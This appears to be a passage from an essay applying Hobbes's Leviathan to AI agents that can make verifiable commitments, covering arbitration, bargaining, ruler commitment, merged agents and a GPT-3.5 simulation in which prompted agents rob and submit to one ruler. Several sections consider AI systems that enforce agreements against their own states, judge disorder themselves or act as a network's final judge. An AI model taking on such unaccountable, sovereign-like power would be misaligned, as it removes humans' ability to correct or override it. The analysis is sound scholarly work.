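*Treaty-Following AI* recognises that a tribunal might drift from what the states intended, and that they might then withdraw. The right to withdraw limits the damage a bad tribunal can do. But a delegate that can withdraw whenever it dislikes a ruling has bound itself to little, while giving up that right means accepting terms that do not exist yet. A and B could compromise by capping the loss any ruling may impose. For instance, the arbitrator could order B to move up to 60 batteries under joint guard, but could not order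 it to close a hospital. In the numerical example, a cap that reduced the loss from 100 to 15 would lower the minimum acceptable chance of winning from 87% to 44%, so two equal parties could agree on a fair arbitrator. Disputes too large for the cap would remain unsettled.

### Evidence that arbitration holds when the stakes are high

Existing experiments provide little evidence about any of this. In the contract experiments by Wyse, Bustos and colleagues and by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, software could read every relevant move exactly. A player might regret a contract but could not dispute how it applied to a move, such as whether a chip counted as red.

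A better experiment would give two agents an agreement containing a term that each could honestly read in its own favour. They would discover the disagreement only after both had carried out the agreement for a while. An arbitrator with no power to enforce its ruling would then decide. The agents' human owners would have substantial money at stake and would keep their real-world power to switch off or replace an agent. Researchers would vary how much a party loses if the ruling goes against it, while holding fixed the loss from leaving the dispute unsettled. They would also include owners who sincerely thought the ruling immoral, since Lloyd's reading suggests that such owners would be the hardest to hold to it.

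Researchers can test Hobbes's claim that a judge needs a sword only when the losing owner would do better by walking away than by obeying the ruling. Obedience to minor rulings would prove nothing, because a loser obeys willingly when continuing the dispute would be worse. If losing owners left their agents running even when walking away was better for them, and did so about as often when the loss was very large as when it was moderate, Hobbes would be wrong. Researchers would also have to count the ways of resisting a ruling without openly disobeying it, such as disputing the arbitrator's jurisdiction, withholding evidence or refusing to appoint a successor. If these became more common as the stakes rose, perfect obedience to the rulings that were issued would be misleading.

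## Whether a network of binding promises still needs a sovereign

Hobbes gives a single office the tasks of enforcing agreements and giving final judgment, along with power not limited by law, but in principle these could be separated. Two companies in a dispute can hire an arbitrator who has no police, and a bailiff who has no say in who was right can later collect the money. Agents that could bind themselves could enforce their own covenants and commit in advance to obey an arbitrator. Neither step gives anyone unlimited power, so Hobbes needs a further argument for unlimited power.

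### Why Hobbes keeps the powers together

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes lists the sovereign's rights, which include making laws, judging disputes, commanding the army, raising money, controlling what people teach and deciding who deserves honour. He thinks a ruler who gives one of them away makes the others useless. Without the army, nobody carries out the judgments of his courts, and without money he has no army. If others control doctrine, they can frighten his subjects into rebellion with talk of spirits. Hobbes blames the English Civil War on the widespread belief that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers.

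Hobbes's reasons for keeping the sovereign's powers together all assume that people can disobey. A court needs no army if the losing side has already bound itself to comply, and an army needs no tax collectors if the payments that fund it go out automatically. Agents that can verifiably bind themselves could therefore divide these powers.

However, bodies that share power may also disagree about how to use it. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes a mixed government in which an assembly raises money, one man commands, and new laws need the consent of both and of a third party. He compares it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side, and says that a third man growing out of the other side would have made the comparison exact. He worries that such a state will run short of money when its parts cannot agree on taxes. Agents could bind themselves to a rule for breaking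 deadlocks, such as renewing last year's budget, but a peacetime budget would be little help in the first year of a war.

### The regress argument

Suppose a ruler accepts a limit of 10% on taxes and then adds a 5% fee for using the roads. Somebody has to decide whether the fee is a tax. If the ruler decides, the limit barely constrains him. If each subject decides, they will disagree, and Hobbes expects them to fight. If a court decides and can punish the ruler, the court is above him. The court is then the real sovereign if it has no limits, and if it does have limits, somebody has to judge whether it has exceeded them.

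In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that putting the laws above the sovereign also puts a judge and a punishing power above him, "which is to make a new Soveraign". The new sovereign then needs a third to punish it, and so on without end. In chapter 19, Hobbes applies the same reasoning to ancient Sparta, where the kings led the armies but officials called ephors could limit them. He concludes that the ephors were sovereign and the kings were their ministers.

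If every dispute is to have an answer, some decision must be final, but whoever makes it need not hold every other power. A court could have the last word on taxes without writing laws or commanding soldiers. Hobbes would ask how such a court could enforce its rulings against a ruler who does command soldiers. Among human beings, this is hard to answer. It is easier if the ruler's treasury cannot release money that the court has forbidden him to spend.

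Hobbes's own sovereign doesn't end private judgment either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his subjects may resist when their lives are in danger, and they owe no obedience to a ruler who can no longer protect them. If each subject judges whether the protection is adequate, people have arguably never left the state of nature. Hobbes's contemporary Bishop Bramhall called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism" for this reason. Hobbes could reply that subjects have to make this judgment only in emergencies. But a defender of limited government can make much the same reply, since clear limits on government should seldom cause disputes.

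### A sovereign outside the covenant

Hobbes's sovereign cannot break the founding covenant because his subjects make it only with one another. *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution* contains four reasons why he makes no covenant of his own:

1. Before there is a commonwealth, the multitude is not yet one person, so he has no single party to covenant with.
2. Separate covenants with each subject would be void once he held power. Each subject has authorised everything he does, so anyone who accused him of a breach would be accusing himself.
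3. If some people said he had broken a covenant and others denied it, no judge could decide between them, and they would be back to the sword.
4. Covenants are only words and breath. Their force comes from the "untyed hands" of the sovereign, and nobody else has the force to tie them.

The first reason is the easiest to answer, since agents could make identical agreements with a future ruler, all taking effect at the same moment. The second assumes that subjects authorise everything the ruler does, but they might prefer to authorise only certain acts. The third is again the problem of the final judge.

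Verifiable commitment answers the fourth reason. In chapter 21, Hobbes calls laws "artificial chains" that hold "by the danger, though not by the difficulty of breaking them". They cannot hold a ruler, who is in no danger from his own police. A verifiable commitment could bind even him, because it doesn't depend on the danger of punishment.

### Bargaining in place of most government

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, makes an ambitious proposal for replacing government with agreements. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and his neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining cost little. Bargaining usually costs a lot because the people affected have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose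 general rules instead. Krier expects personal AI agents to remove most of these costs.

For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma could charge diesel lorries a high price to enter the street. A lorry's agent would compare the price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needed the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents would lower their prices to let her through.

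Some deals need the consent of many people, and any of them can hold out for more. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, Krier suggests that the homeowners form a voluntary club. Each privately states the lowest payment he would accept, and software combines these figures into one offer. Krier thinks such a club can make it best for owners to state their true figures, but this depends on how it sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 10 and 40, and the club pays everyone the highest figure stated. The third owner can say 45 and get 45 if the developer still agrees. If the developer names the price instead and the owners share it equally, nobody gains by lying. But an offer of 90 fails even though the three need only 60 between them, because the third owner's share is only 30.

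Krier's other remedies include making an owner who claims a huge value for his home pay tax on that value, and making a group that blocks a project compensate those who lose out as a result. These might work, but a determined holdout would not volunteer for either, so somebody has to impose them, much as Hobbes's majority binds the people who voted against it.

Krier would keep the state but wants it to become a "framework guarantor" that defines property, runs courts and protects constitutional rights. Citizens would still decide through democratic politics where bargaining starts, such as whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. The state would also prevent catastrophes, since bargaining is not a suitable way to deal with someone who plans to release a deadly pathogen.

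Escrow could take over some of the courts' work, as Krier notes, because it can hold the lorry's fee before the lorry enters the street. But a person with a pathogen has made no commitment for escrow to enforce, and no contract can settle who owned the right to quiet before the bargaining began. Krier's agents mainly replace the planner who decides where lorries may drive. Hobbes doesn't need that planner. He leaves subjects free to buy, sell and contract wherever the law is silent, so Krier's economy could exist under his sovereign.

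### The ruler's promise

The remaining state also has a commitment problem. The economist Daron Acemoglu has asked why rulers and subjects don't bargain their way to good government, as Coase's polluter and neighbour bargain over smoke. As Krier summarises it, people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later, because nobody outside the state enforces a contract with the sovereign.

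Suppose a farmer can spend 4 to grow a crop worth 10, and the ruler promises to take only 3. The farmer would make a profit of 3. But once the crop is harvested, the ruler can take all of it. A farmer who expects this plants nothing, and both get 0. The ruler would be better off if he could bind himself to his promise, because the farmer would then plant and the ruler would collect 3.

Hobbes doubts that rulers want to exploit their subjects, since a ruler's strength depends on theirs. That dependence gives the ruler a reason to leave them enough for next year's planting, but not to spare this year's crop when he needs money at once.

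Krier's answer is to make exploitation less worthwhile. If agents publicly record what everything is worth, theft by the state becomes easier to see. Automated audits, monitoring of public spending and anti-corruption agents would also make theft harder. In the farming example, the ruler keeps his promise if breaking it would make him lose at least 7 through protest and reduced support. If the crop is worth 100 and he has promised to take 30, he must stand to lose at least 70. Transparency therefore works best against small abuses. It also depends on auditors whom a ruler may be able to replace, and the public may learn what he has taken without being able to get it back.

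### Binding the enforcer

A better use of commitment technology might be to bind the enforcer, so that he cannot take the whole crop. This would suit John Locke, who wanted limited government. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke compared people who submit to an absolute ruler for safety with people who avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. He held that the people should judge whether a government had betrayed its trust. Hobbes's regress argument is directed at views of this kind, because the people may disagree.

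Verifiable commitment allows a different answer. If the treasury's software cannot collect more than 10% of anyone's income, the limit can't be breached, so nobody has to judge or punish a breach and the regress doesn't start.

This works only for limits that software can measure. The treasury could count a road fee towards the 10% if the fee passed through its accounts, but not the toll that a private company charged after buying the road from the ruler. A rule that allows extra taxes during an invasion needs somebody to decide whether one is happening. Terms like these still need a final judge, although he needs no power beyond deciding them.

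The limit also has to hold against force, since a ruler with loyal soldiers could seize the treasury's computers. This would be harder if AI agents did most of the soldiers' work and had verifiably bound themselves to refuse such an order. Binding an enforcer may therefore become easier as machines replace the people who carry out his commands, provided that he doesn't control the machines' code.

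Somebody may also have the power to change that code. Hobbes argues in chapter 20 that whoever wants to reduce the sovereign's power must submit to a greater power that can limit it. If a committee can rewrite the treasury's software, he would call the committee sovereign. But if the founders fixed the limit and left nobody able to alter it, no living person imposes it. Hobbes's regress argument doesn't cover this case, because he thinks limits have force only when someone stands ready to enforce them.

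Hobbes also objects to limited rulers in chapter 29, where he warns that kings who accept too little power often plan to take it back. When they do, it looks unjust and gives their subjects a reason to rebel, with help from foreign states that are glad to weaken a neighbour. For example, William the Conqueror swore not to infringe the liberty of the Church, and a century later the Pope supported Archbishop Thomas Becket against Henry II. A ruler who could not take power back would avoid this kind of rebellion, but he would also lack that power in an emergency that required it.

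States could use similar devices to keep agreements with each other. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how the United States and China might enforce an agreement to share the resources that advanced AI makes available. Each country could install AI systems that hold it to the terms, even if it later wants to break them, by threatening to do enough damage at home to deter it. Each would have to let the other inspect its systems, and even then might find it hard to tell whether the other's would work.

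Two great powers could also build a joint army under AI systems bound to enforce their agreement. In the past, an international army strong enough to be useful would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks machines that both sides designed could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. But the proposed army would also maintain order more generally, which is a much vaguer job than enforcing a division of resources. If the machines decided for themselves what counted as disorder, and had enough force to restrain both powers, they would be close to a sovereign.

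### Merging into one agent

Hobbes says that founding a commonwealth takes more than agreement. In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, he calls the commonwealth "a reall Unitie of them all", because one person now acts for everyone. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI strategy, suggested in 2019 that AIs might unite more literally and coordinate easily by merging into one agent whose goal combines theirs.

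Suppose one agent wants to build hospitals and another wants to plant forests. If the first took over the second and promised to plant some trees in return, it could break the promise once it was in charge. Instead, the two could build a third agent that pursued both goals, check its design, and hand over everything they owned. Neither would then have to trust the other to keep a promise. They would still have to agree on how to combine their goals and make sure that neither had kept a copy of itself and some resources.

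This unity would go further than Hobbes's, in which the subjects and the sovereign keep their own desires. Hobbes admits in chapter 19 that a ruler usually puts his private interest, including that of his family and friends, ahead of the public interest when the two conflict. He prefers monarchy partly because he thinks a king's private interest is the same as the public interest. A correctly designed merged agent would have no private interest. Acemoglu's problem would disappear for the agents that merged, since there would be no separate ruler to exploit them. It would remain for their human owners, who had not merged and might later want different things.

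A complete network of irrevocable commitments could have much the same effect without a merger. If every agent had bound itself to a particular action in every possible situation, together they would carry out a single plan that none of them could change. Because they could not disobey, they would not be subjects in Hobbes's sense. In chapter 20 he distinguishes a servant, whose master trusts him to move about freely and who is obliged to obey, from a slave in chains, who has no such obligation and may escape if he can. The agents would be more like the slave, although they would have bound themselves.

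Whether this network counts as a sovereign depends partly on how the word is defined, but the practical question is whether it leaves anything for a ruler to decide. Even 20 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, so agents could not list every situation. They would have to use general rules, and whatever person or program interpreted those rules in new cases would be a final judge.

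A merged agent could interpret its own goal and respond to new events. But it would have one judgment and all of its members' strength, and it would owe them nothing under any covenant, because they would no longer exist as separate parties. This describes Hobbes's sovereign almost exactly, and merging removes the conflict between ruler and subjects only because no subjects remain.

### Defending the network

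Agents that never joined the network may attack it, and Hobbes thinks that allies who each follow their own judgment cannot defend themselves. *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth* also says that no fixed number of allies is enough. They must be strong enough that the enemy they fear doesn't expect to win.

Suppose ten members, each with a strength of 10, face an outsider with a strength of 60. If they disagree about what to defend, and five go to the port and five to the power station, each group has a strength of 50 and the outsider can defeat either one. If all ten go to the same place, their combined strength is 100 and they win there. They need a single plan, but they could choose one without a ruler by binding themselves to follow whichever plan wins a vote. Conditional commitments could also stop members from leaving the fighting to others.

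A vote may be too slow during an attack, and an enemy who could read the members' commitments would know their response in advance. Good defence usually requires some secrecy and freedom to improvise. The members would probably need a commander, at least while the attack lasted.

In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that great assemblies in times of trouble need dictators, whom he calls temporary monarchs, and that these dictators often keep the power they were lent. Agents could prevent this by making the commander's authority expire. Their weapons could be built to stop accepting his orders after 30 days unless most members renewed his authority, and never to fire on a member. Hobbes's claim that whoever commands the army is sovereign assumes that soldiers will obey any order from their general, which these weapons would not do.

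Hobbes's other objection to a temporary commander is that the allies will turn on one another after the victory. This would not apply to members that had bound themselves never to do so. So chapter 17 seems right that joint defence needs one command, at least in a fast-moving war, but wrong that the command must be permanent and cover everything. If attacks never stopped, as with attempts to break into computer systems, members might keep renewing the command, making it permanent in practice but still limited in what it could order.

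The network also has to decide how to treat agents that want to be left alone. In *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, Hobbes says that a man who rejects the majority's choice must submit or remain in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy him without injustice. A network that followed this rule would soon have few outsiders, but its newest members would have joined out of fear of the network itself. Hobbes would accept this, since he thinks a commonwealth can be founded by conquest.

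### An experiment on submission

AI agents in a simulation have come under one ruler in this way. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave nine agents food and land and told them to pursue their own pleasure and status. All nine ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old language model. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. Each remembered the last 30 events that involved it.

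The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it resisted, the stronger agent was only slightly more likely to win. An agent one standard deviation above average strength would beat an agent one standard deviation below average about 60% of the time, which is close to Hobbes's rough equality. If the victim conceded, it permanently became the robber's subordinate and had to let the robber take whatever it wanted, in return for protection from other robbers. If the robber later submitted to another agent, its subordinates did too.

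In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler, in one run on day 21. The researchers also varied the settings, and the table gives averages over all 85 runs.

| Share of all actions | Before one ruler | After one ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
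| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Under a ruler, the agents became much less violent but not noticeably more trusting. They made more trade offers but accepted only about 30% of them, down from 33%.

Dai and colleagues present the result as structurally similar to Hobbes's theory, but acknowledge that it leaves out most of his psychology. The simulation's rules explain much of the result. Nobody could take back a concession, so the number of independent groups could fall but never rise. With nine agents, eight submissions to agents outside one's own group would leave one ruler. The agents still had to be willing to concede, and in some versions they were not. When they could remember only the most recent events, they took more than 90 days on average to unite, or failed to unite. When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely responses, the agents only robbed and resisted.

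The instructions also contributed to the initial war. Dai and colleagues told each agent in its prompt that ethics did not restrain it, that robbery could raise its status, and that glory mattered more than survival. The agents robbed each other even though farming would usually have fed them. An agent with ten units of land could grow five units of food a day on average and needed to eat only one, although the paper describes the starting conditions as scarce.

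In one respect the agents were better placed than Hobbes's people, because the software made their promises of obedience unbreakable. But submission was the only lasting promise they could make, so two agents could not bind themselves to leave each other alone. The experiment therefore shows how a network of binding promises can turn into a monarchy when every promise is a promise to obey, but not whether agents would choose a monarchy over peace between equals. Researchers could test this by offering some groups a mutual ban on robbery, others only submission, and others a choice between the two.

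### The cost of binding oneself for good

A promise that nobody can take back may turn out to be a mistake. In chapter 29, Hobbes tells how the people of Athens made it a capital crime to propose renewing their war for the island of Salamis, which left them with an enemy at their gates. The statesman Solon got around the law by pretending to be mad and making the proposal in verse. Hobbes uses the story to show how much harm even one small limit on a government can do. A well-built verifiable commitment would leave no room for such a trick.

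Forethought explains why agents might still want to bind themselves early. Suppose two great powers control 10 units of resources each, and one will eventually gain a lead that lets it take nearly everything, leaving the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Neither knows who will win. Both value every tenfold increase equally, whether from 10 units to 100 or from 100 to 1,000, so an even chance of winning is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agree now to share equally, each can have 5,000.

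The opportunity for agreement ends once one side is more than about 92% sure of winning, because that side then prefers to take its chances. It would also leave an existing agreement at that point if it could, so the agreement protects the weaker side only if it is hard to leave. Permanence is therefore most valuable when the parties know least about what they are giving up.

Parties to a binding promise may later see that they reasoned badly, even given what they knew at the time. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government handed every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Circumstances also change. If a commitment has a 2% chance each year of becoming harmful, it has a 45% chance of doing so within 30 years and an 87% chance within a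 century.

Forethought discusses several safeguards. The parties could set an expiry date or negotiate in stages. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, provided for a review after 30 years. But whichever side is stronger when talks reopen will get better terms, so both may race to become stronger. The parties could also cap what anyone may sign away, for instance at 10% of a person's claim on future resources. A cap limits the damage without requiring anyone to decide whether a particular deal was foolish.

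Another safeguard is a clause that lets a future AI model cancel a deal it considers badly conceived. This would correct more mistakes than a cap, but if every agreement in a network contained the clause, the model could undo any of them and would be the network's final judge. The members would have to choose the model before they knew how it would reason.

The members could instead keep the power to amend their commitments themselves. Suppose ten members face a change they need, and each is independently 95% likely to see this. If they require unanimity, they will make the change only 60% of the time. If eight votes are enough, they will make it 99% of the time. But eight members who can change any term can also remove the terms that protect the other two, and Hobbes would recognise them as a sovereign assembly. The members could avoid this by making a few protections, such as the ban on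 attacking one another, impossible to change by any vote. They would then risk another Salamis, in which they cannot make a change they need, only for those few terms.
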